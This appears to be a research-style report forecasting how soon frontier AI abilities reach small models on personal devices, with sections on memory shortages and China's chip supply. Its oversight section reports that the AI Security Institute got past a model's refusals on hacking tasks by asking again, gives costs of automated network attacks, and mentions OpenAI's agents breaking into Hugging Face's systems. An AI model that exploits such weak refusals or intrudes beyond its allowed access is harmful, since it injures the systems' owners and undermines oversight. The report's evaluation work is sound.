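The last row shows a gain of 35 points in 13 months, or 2.7 points a month. At that rate, the 3 points gained from extra memory equal about five weeks of progress in models.

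The dates when models passed each score support this. The next table uses Epoch AI's data to compare the first model under each size limit to do so, regardless of which card was on sale at the time.

| GPQA-Diamond score | First model up to 40 billion parameters | First model up to 28 billion | Time saved by the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | September 2024 | December 2024 | 2.8 months |
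| 55% | November 2024 | December 2024 | 0.5 months |
| 60% | January 2025 | March 2025 | 1.8 months |
| 65% | March 2025 | April 2025 | 1.4 months |
| 70% | July 2025 | none by August 2025 | – |

Even these figures may overstate the role of memory, because Epoch AI allows generously for the cache. By the earlier calculation, Qwen3 32B needs about 22 GB with a short context, so it would barely fit on the older card.

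If card memory had stopped growing in 2024, gaming cards would probably have reached these scores one to three months later. If developers had stopped releasing better small models, the cards would hardly have caught up. A forecast should therefore start from progress in models and treat the device mainly as a limit on model size. Hardware matters more for speed, as the comparison of two MacBooks showed.

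### The same exercise in 2026

Epoch AI has not repeated the study, but newer scores allow a similar comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, released in February, scored 42 on Artificial Analysis' index, level with GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, according to *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). It also scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a score that Grok 4 was the first to exceed in Epoch AI's data. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* reports an LM Arena rating of 1,451 for Gemma 4 31B.

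| Measure | Average delay in 2025 | Small model in 2026 | Frontier model it matched | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 | Qwen3.5 27B, February | Grok 4, July 2025 | 7.5 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 | Qwen3.5 27B, February | GPT-5 (medium), August 2025 | 6.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 | Qwen3.8 27B, August | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | about 5 |
| LM Arena | 12.4 | Gemma 4 31B, April | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 12.3 |

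The third row comes from Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. According to yaroslavvb, GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to reach 51 on that version of the index, so its match with Qwen3.8 27B is approximate. Qwen3.8 27B also scored within a point of two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Its 4-bit version fits on a gaming card. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B GPTQ Int4* lists that version at 19.5 GB, compared with 55.6 GB at 16 bits.

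By these measures, the delay has barely changed since 2025. The August result might mean it is starting to shrink, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a trend.

The delay is longer on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists a score of 144 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter open model from February 2026. The first frontier model at that level was Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, so the delay was about 11 months.

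Four months into that delay, in July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached about the same score as Gemini, but this open model was far too large for a gaming card. A 35-billion-parameter model took another seven months to reach that level. The smaller model answered 20% of the questions on a test of factual recall, while the larger one answered 40%, which is consistent with the earlier finding that facts are hard to compress.

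The two stages can change separately. Epoch AI found that open models of any size trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months in the period to October 2025. The estimate rises to six months if the open model's best-estimate score must exceed the closed model's, not just be statistically hard to distinguish from it.

### Laptops and phones

A laptop with 16 GB of memory can comfortably hold a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a ranking of small open models, scored K2 Horizon 7B at 256 on a newer index and Gemma 4 31B, which is more than four times as large, at 253. Gemma had matched GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting on the older index, so a 7-billion-parameter model reached roughly that level no more than 16 months after GPT-5's release.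 This estimate could easily be off by several months because it links two indexes through one model.

For phones, the science test gives shorter delays than that:

| Phone-sized model | GPQA-Diamond | Frontier model it matched | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 4B, August 2025 | 61% | o1-mini, September 2024 | 11 |
| Nanbeige4-3B, November 2025 | 82% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 8 |

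The second result looks suspiciously high, because the much larger Qwen3 30B-A3B scored only 73% in the same list, Wizwand's *Scientific Reasoning on GPQA Diamond (avg@3)*. Nanbeige's models also depend on very long reasoning, as the one-minute phone tests showed.

K2 Horizon 7B would fit on a phone with 12 GB of memory, since its weights take about 4.3 GB at 4 bits. An iPhone 17 Pro would generate at most 18 tokens per second with it, and probably about 12, at which rate 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 14 minutes. Whether that is fast enough to say the capability has reached the phone depends on what the user needs it for.

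Reasonable planning ranges for the delay are 6 to 12 months for a top gaming card and 10 to 18 months for a good phone or a 16 GB laptop. An ability that first appeared in a public model in November 2026 would then reach gaming cards between May and November 2027, and phones and laptops between September 2027 and May 2028.

The later ends of these ranges deserve more weight than the past record suggests, because frontier models are now improving faster. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared. It then rose from 159 in April 2026 to 173 by the end of the year, almost matching that yearly gain in about seven months. It is not yet clear whether small models can improve that quickly, and past delays only measure how fast they caught up with older models.

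### What can make the delay misleading

Lambert (2026) objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number hides which abilities the models cover. For example, the Qwen3.8 27B model card, copied on AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.8 27B*, compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026. Qwen scores 79 to Opus's 64 on Alibaba's own coding test, but 31 to Opus's 40 on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects. A forecaster could use these results to argue either that the delay is under six months or that it is longer.

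Developers can also tune small models to well-known tests. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, probably for this reason. Scores also depend on who runs the test. The Decoder reports a developer's figure of 84% for Gemma 4 31B on GPQA-Diamond, which implies a delay of about 10 months, while Epoch AI measured 76%, which implies 14 months. The most reliable estimates use tests released after the small model, with the same organisation testing both the small model and the frontier model.

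Every estimate here also assumes that companies keep publishing weights. If they stopped, existing models would remain available, but personal devices would stop catching up with the frontier. For now, the supply doesn't depend on one company. In the December ranking, Alibaba's Qwen4 35B-A3B and a model from the American start-up Thinking Machines are tied for first place at 300 points, and a Nanbeige model has 299.

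The delay before a frontier capability reaches personal devices also depends on distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's output. In September 2024, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond. Four months later, DeepSeek trained a model of the same size and family on the output of its much larger R1, and that model scored 62%. Small models can improve this quickly because they can learn from stronger ones. If leading developers kept their best models private, or limited how others could use the output, the delay would probably grow. It would also become harder to measure, because the public record would no longer show how capable the best models were.

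The gap is often wider on agent tasks. On Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, Qwen3.5 Flash finished with $463 and the best model with $16,843. But Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 (medium) by 55 to 46 on Artificial Analysis' index of agent tasks. Small models seem to do well on the kinds of agent work that developers now train for, and badly on long tasks that require consistent decisions.

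Speed is another obstacle for agents on personal devices. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports 28.8 minutes per task at 64 tokens per second, which is about 110,000 tokens per task. An RTX 5090 should generate tokens at about that speed. A MacBook with an M5 Max would generate about 21 tokens per second and need almost an hour and a half. Reading the inputs would add time on both devices.

### What the delay means for oversight

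A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model, but nobody can do this for a copy on a private device. The delay before the access effect lets more people use a dangerous ability is the time society has to prepare. Pilz and colleagues argue that protective measures depend on the length of this delay, and that governments should use it by requiring leading developers to evaluate their models for such abilities and share what they find. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that frontier capabilities will probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

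Hacking is the best-measured case. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short security tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. One full network attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the network attacks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a delay of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, using a different set of tests.

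Safeguards built into the weights gave little protection. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking again.

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so these delays apply to someone with access to a server. If shrinking a hacking ability to fit a gaming card takes about seven months, as it did for general ability in Alibaba's models, the total delay would be 11 to 14 months. Serious attackers don't have to wait, because they can rent servers. AISI estimates that one long attack run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The risk from organised crime therefore begins when any capable open model is released. The date the ability reaches personal devices matters more for people who wouldn't rent a server, or who want to avoid leaving records with a hosting company.

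Preparation also has to finish within the delay. If a capability spreads in one year, a defence that takes hospitals or small firms two years to install will come too late. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Policy may also be aimed at the wrong models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the US government's voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risk so far does not cover open ones.

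### The case that the danger is smaller

Defenders can use stronger models than attackers if they get access to them first. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading models could find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found such a gap when it judged GLM-5.2, an open model, "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions.

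The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The disagreement is partly about how quickly defenders can act, which varies by field. Software companies can send a fix to millions of machines in days, so a lead of several months is valuable if they use it. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may strongly favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model. In that field, a year's delay would mostly give defenders time to restrict access to materials or stockpile treatments.

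The limits of small devices also reduce the danger, though mainly by slowing attackers down. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each network attack. In Artificial Analysis' tests of Qwen3.8 27B, about 1.3% of tokens were output. At that share, an RTX 5090 would need about six hours to generate the output for one attack, plus time to process the other tokens. A phone would take days and overheat. Small models also have weak factual recall, but web search can partly make up for it. Memory may be the hardest limit to overcome, because long attacks need long contexts, and a 19.5 GB model leaves only about 12 GB for them on a 32 GB card.

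## Adjusting a forecast for shortages and export controls

The estimated delays for phones and laptops apply only if people can buy a device with enough memory, and the training forecasts apply only if developers can buy the chips. In 2026, neither condition was met for everyone, because data centres outbid phone makers for memory and export controls kept the best accelerators from Chinese developers. The device and training forecasts therefore need separate corrections for supply.

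### Why phones and data centres compete for memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies. Phones and laptops also use DRAM, so HBM competes with their memory for the same factories. Saleem reports in *You Can Blame LPDDR5X For Smartphone Price Increases In 2026* that HBM dies are 35% to 45% larger than comparable ordinary DRAM dies. A silicon wafer therefore yields 26% to 31% fewer of them. On that basis, the 288 GB on one Rubin GPU takes as much silicon as the memory of 32 to 35 phones with 12 GB each.

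Rubin explains only a small part of the shortage. At 72,000 GPUs a month, it uses enough silicon for about 29 million such phones a year, but phone makers shipped 1.27 billion in 2025. Other accelerators need HBM too, and AI servers use ordinary memory and flash storage. AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available capacity for both, according to a December forecast by the market research firm IDC, summarised in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

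Supply has grown, but slowly. IDC (2025) expected DRAM output to rise 16% in 2026, which is below the historical norm. Suppose AI's share of that output rose from 40% (an assumption) to 50% in the same year. If 2025 output was 100 units, everyone else's supply would fall from 60 units to 58, or about 3%, even though total output rose.

Memory prices rose sharply as a result. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated that the price of the newer type of phone memory rose 78% to 83% in one quarter. Memory had been 15% to 20% of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone. Killian's *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* (2026) reported that by July memory was up to 64% of the total cost of cheaper phones.

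### IDC's forecast for phones and PCs

Gangwar reports that, in IDC's December forecast, the average phone price would rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. Phone shipments would fall 14% and PC shipments 13.9% in 2026, and both would fall by more than 11% in 2027. Shipments of phones under $200 would fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

The average price overstates what a buyer of a given phone pays. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) notes that the average rises when cheap phones disappear, even if no phone costs more. Subtracting the cheap phones from IDC's totals leaves 734 million phones above $200 in 2025 and 773 million in 2027, so the whole fall is in phones under $200, though some of the 773 million probably used to cost less than that. Few of the cheap phones could run a useful model,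 so we can infer little about on-device AI from falling shipments alone.

IDC's forecasts have also moved a lot:

| Date of forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +1.9% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | about −3% (implied) |
| December 2026 | −14% | −12.6% |

The 2026 figure stayed within a range of four percentage points, but the 2027 figure fell by more than 14 points in ten months. When the shortage will end is just as uncertain. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028. TrendForce expects contract prices to start falling in the first quarter of that year, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), and Gangwar cites industry sources who say 2029 or 2030. A forecaster should test at least an early and a late end date.

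### Evidence that makers are cutting memory

Holt (2026) reports in *Google's Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL have less RAM* that the two phones cost about $100 more than the previous models but have less memory, with 12 GB in the base versions. TrendForce found in May that 16 GB was becoming rarer in high-end phones, that mid-range phones were going back to 8 GB and that entry-level phones mostly had about 4 GB. A leak described by Gangwar (2026) in *Big downgrade* suggests similar cuts in 2027, but no maker has confirmed it.

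Yet TrendForce expects the average phone sold in 2026 to have 8.5 GB of memory, 10% more than a year earlier, again because cheap phones are disappearing. If a shop sells one phone with 3 GB and one with 12 GB, the average is 7.5 GB. If it drops the cheap phone and cuts the other to 8 GB, the average rises to 8 GB, even though the best phone now has less memory. A forecaster who extrapolates the average would miss that cut, so it's better to track the typical amount of memory in each price range.

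### What a smaller memory does to the largest model

This table applies the earlier memory check to each configuration. It sets aside 4 GB for the system and other apps and 1 GB for the cache and working space, and assumes 0.61 bytes per parameter.

| Phone memory | Left for weights | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 11 GB | 18 billion parameters |
| 12 GB | 7 GB | 11 billion |
| 8 GB | 3 GB | 5 billion |
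| 4 GB | none | none |

Cutting a device's memory from 12 GB to 8 GB removes a third of the memory but shrinks the largest model that fits by 57%, because the system still needs as much memory as before. If the system needed 3 GB instead of 4, the largest model would shrink by 50%.

Better small models can eventually make up for this. In Epoch AI's data on gaming cards, raising the size limit by a factor of 1.4 let models reach most scores about one to three months earlier. The difference between 12 GB and 8 GB is a factor of 2.3, or about two and a half such steps, which suggests a delay of roughly three to eight months. This estimate is rough because it comes from larger models and a single science test. For factual knowledge, which barely compresses, the delay could last until phones have more memory again.

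The stock of phones in use changes even more slowly. As a hypothetical example, if makers sold a steady 300 million mid-range phones a year and the share with 12 GB of memory fell from a half to a quarter, 75 million fewer phones a year could hold an 11-billion-parameter model, even if every phone had a faster chip. IDC also expects people to keep their devices for longer (*Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes*, 2026). TrendForce reports that phone makers are responding to the shortage with services that rely more on the cloud, which would give them less reason to fit more memory.

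Growth in data centres can slow on-device AI even while phone chips improve. A forecaster can leave the date a capability reaches top phones almost unchanged, because those phones mostly keep 12 GB of memory. For a typical new phone, a forecaster can reasonably add three to eight months while the shortage lasts. The date when most people own a capable phone is delayed by more, and depends mainly on when they next replace their phones.

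### How few chips China has

China is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much hardware matters, because its developers have good researchers and plenty of electricity but few advanced chips. One of its largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, which gave 286 megawatts of power for computing across four buildings. They then worked out when each building began operating and used Huawei's sales four months before each date to estimate which chips were inside.

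The result is about 113,000 Huawei Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, or 5% using the 1.5 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI lists for Colossus 2 in November. Horinger has roughly 30% of Colossus 2's power, so it is much shorter of chips than of electricity, though one of Horinger's four buildings was not yet running.

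The gap in total production is larger. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Memory is the bottleneck here too. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are a version for prefill, which needs less bandwidth, so they probably use memory closer to a phone's.

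Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on inference. The Ascend 950DT delivers less than a third of the 4-bit arithmetic per dollar of Nvidia's B300, but about the same bandwidth per dollar if it costs around $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes. This helps explain why Chinese developers use Huawei's chips for inference. DeepSeek says the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), though serving a model tests a chip less than training one does.

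Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. That many chips could supply enough compute. If the model uses 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, it needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. 50,000 chips with half an H100's speed, running at 30% of their peak, would finish in about two weeks. Software is a more likely problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

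### What the gap between models implies

The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the delays reported earlier for open models roughly measure the gap between China and the United States. They were four to six months on Epoch AI's broad index in early 2026 and four to seven months on hacking tests. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) goes further and places China "at the frontier of the global model race". But these comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released, so the true gap is probably longer.

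To see whether four to seven months is long or short, a forecaster can calculate the gap that a shortage of compute should produce by itself. If the leader has k times as much compute and effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then:

gap in years = ln k ÷ ln G

With fivefold annual growth in training compute and threefold annual software progress, G is 15. The table gives the gap in months, assuming both sides have equally good software.

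| Leader's advantage in compute | No software progress | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (hypothetical) | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 14-fold (Colossus 2 over Horinger) | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 25-fold (Nvidia's 2026 output over Huawei's) | 24 | 14 | 10 |

The observed gap of four to seven months is shorter than any prediction in the last two rows. By the formula, it corresponds to a 2.5- to 10-fold disadvantage, depending on the rate of software progress. Either hardware matters less than the formula implies, or Chinese developers benefit from much more compute than domestic chips provide.

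One training run doesn't need a country's whole stock of chips. Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours, which Horinger could supply in about 127 days if its chips ran as efficiently as xAI's. American companies have many more chips, but they also use them to serve customers and run experiments. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that test scores can converge while the US keeps a large lead in total compute, and that this lead matters for how widely each country can use AI. In September, Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). A chip shortage can therefore limit how many users and agents a country can serve long before it affects the country's best test score.

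### What confounds the comparison

Rented chips are the largest unknown. Export controls have limited which chips a Chinese company can buy, but according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, in May 2026 there was no cap on how many it could rent over the internet, including Blackwells. Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. If they rent out several times what Huawei supplies, the table's 25-fold row is the wrong one to use.

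The US government has since tried to close this route. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that a rule in force since November 19 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It is too early to see any effect on models, because those released in the next few months will mostly come from training that began before the rule. A useful test is whether the gap has widened by late 2027.

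Distillation also obscures the role of hardware, because a Chinese model trained on an American model's output benefits from the American developer's chips. Published research does the same, since a developer may need only the paper to copy a method that took thousands of GPUs to discover. All three make hardware look less important than it is, because they let a developer with few chips benefit from someone else's.

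Scarcity may also push developers to find more efficient methods. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the change in hardware to greater use of compute-efficient open models. If a shortage speeds up software progress, halving a country's chips reduces its effective compute by less than half. Unlike the confounders above, this is a reason to expect export controls to have a smaller effect, though nobody has measured how much smaller.

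The Chinese case is therefore weak evidence for a low hardware share. It shows that a developer with far fewer domestic chips can stay within several months of the best public models if it can rent chips and can copy and learn from developers that have more, but not how large the gap would be without that help. The 12 to 14 months in the table's middle column is a reasonable guess for that gap, though it could be too low if Chinese software also fell behind.

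Policy can also increase supply just as fast. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank CFR, argues that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these exports would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output, more than any plausible improvement in Huawei's chips would add in a year.

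### A procedure for scenarios

These cases suggest keeping chip progress, supply and software progress as separate inputs:

1. Choose the result to forecast, such as the compute of the largest training run or the date when a mid-range phone can hold a given model, and calculate a baseline.
2. Change the growth in speed per chip and leave everything else alone.
3. Change supply. For training, this is the number of chips a developer can get. For a device, it is the memory in the models people buy.
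4. Change software progress, meaning how fast the compute and the number of parameters needed for a given ability fall.
5. Combine changes only where there is a reason to expect them together.

The example below covers two years. In the baseline, speed per chip grows 1.41-fold a year and the number of chips grows 2.55-fold. Together these give the 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute found earlier for the case where training runs stop getting longer. Software improvements cut the training compute needed by a factor of three each year. The phone has 12 GB of memory, and the chosen ability requires a model with 20 billion parameters today. That number falls by a factor of four each year, near the slow end of what the gaming-card data imply.

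| Change from the baseline | Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute | Months until the phone can hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13-fold | 117-fold | 5 |
| Speed per chip grows 1.2-fold a year | 9-fold | 85-fold | 5 |
| Number of chips grows 1.7-fold a year | 6-fold | 52-fold | 5 |
| Phone has 8 GB | 13-fold | 117-fold | 12 |
| Software progress is 2-fold a year on both measures | 13-fold | 52-fold | 10 |

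Slower chip progress doesn't change when the model fits on the phone, though the phone would generate text more slowly. Having fewer data-centre chips cuts training compute by more than half but doesn't change that date either, at least in this simple version of the forecast. In practice, small models learn from large ones, so a long data-centre shortage would eventually delay small models too. Slower software progress is the only change that affects both effective compute and when the model fits on the phone.

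The last step of the procedure matters most for memory. Phones have less memory in 2026 because data centres are buying more of it, so a shortage scenario should usually move the supply of data-centre chips and the memory in phones in opposite directions. A fall in spending on AI would slow the growth of training compute and, once factories switched back to ordinary memory, could bring 12 GB mid-range phones sooner. For export controls, a scenario should reduce one country's supply of chips and change its rate of software progress. That progress could speed up because developers have more reason to use chips efficiently, or slow down because they have fewer chips for experiments. The evidence doesn't show which will happen, so a forecast for China should include both.
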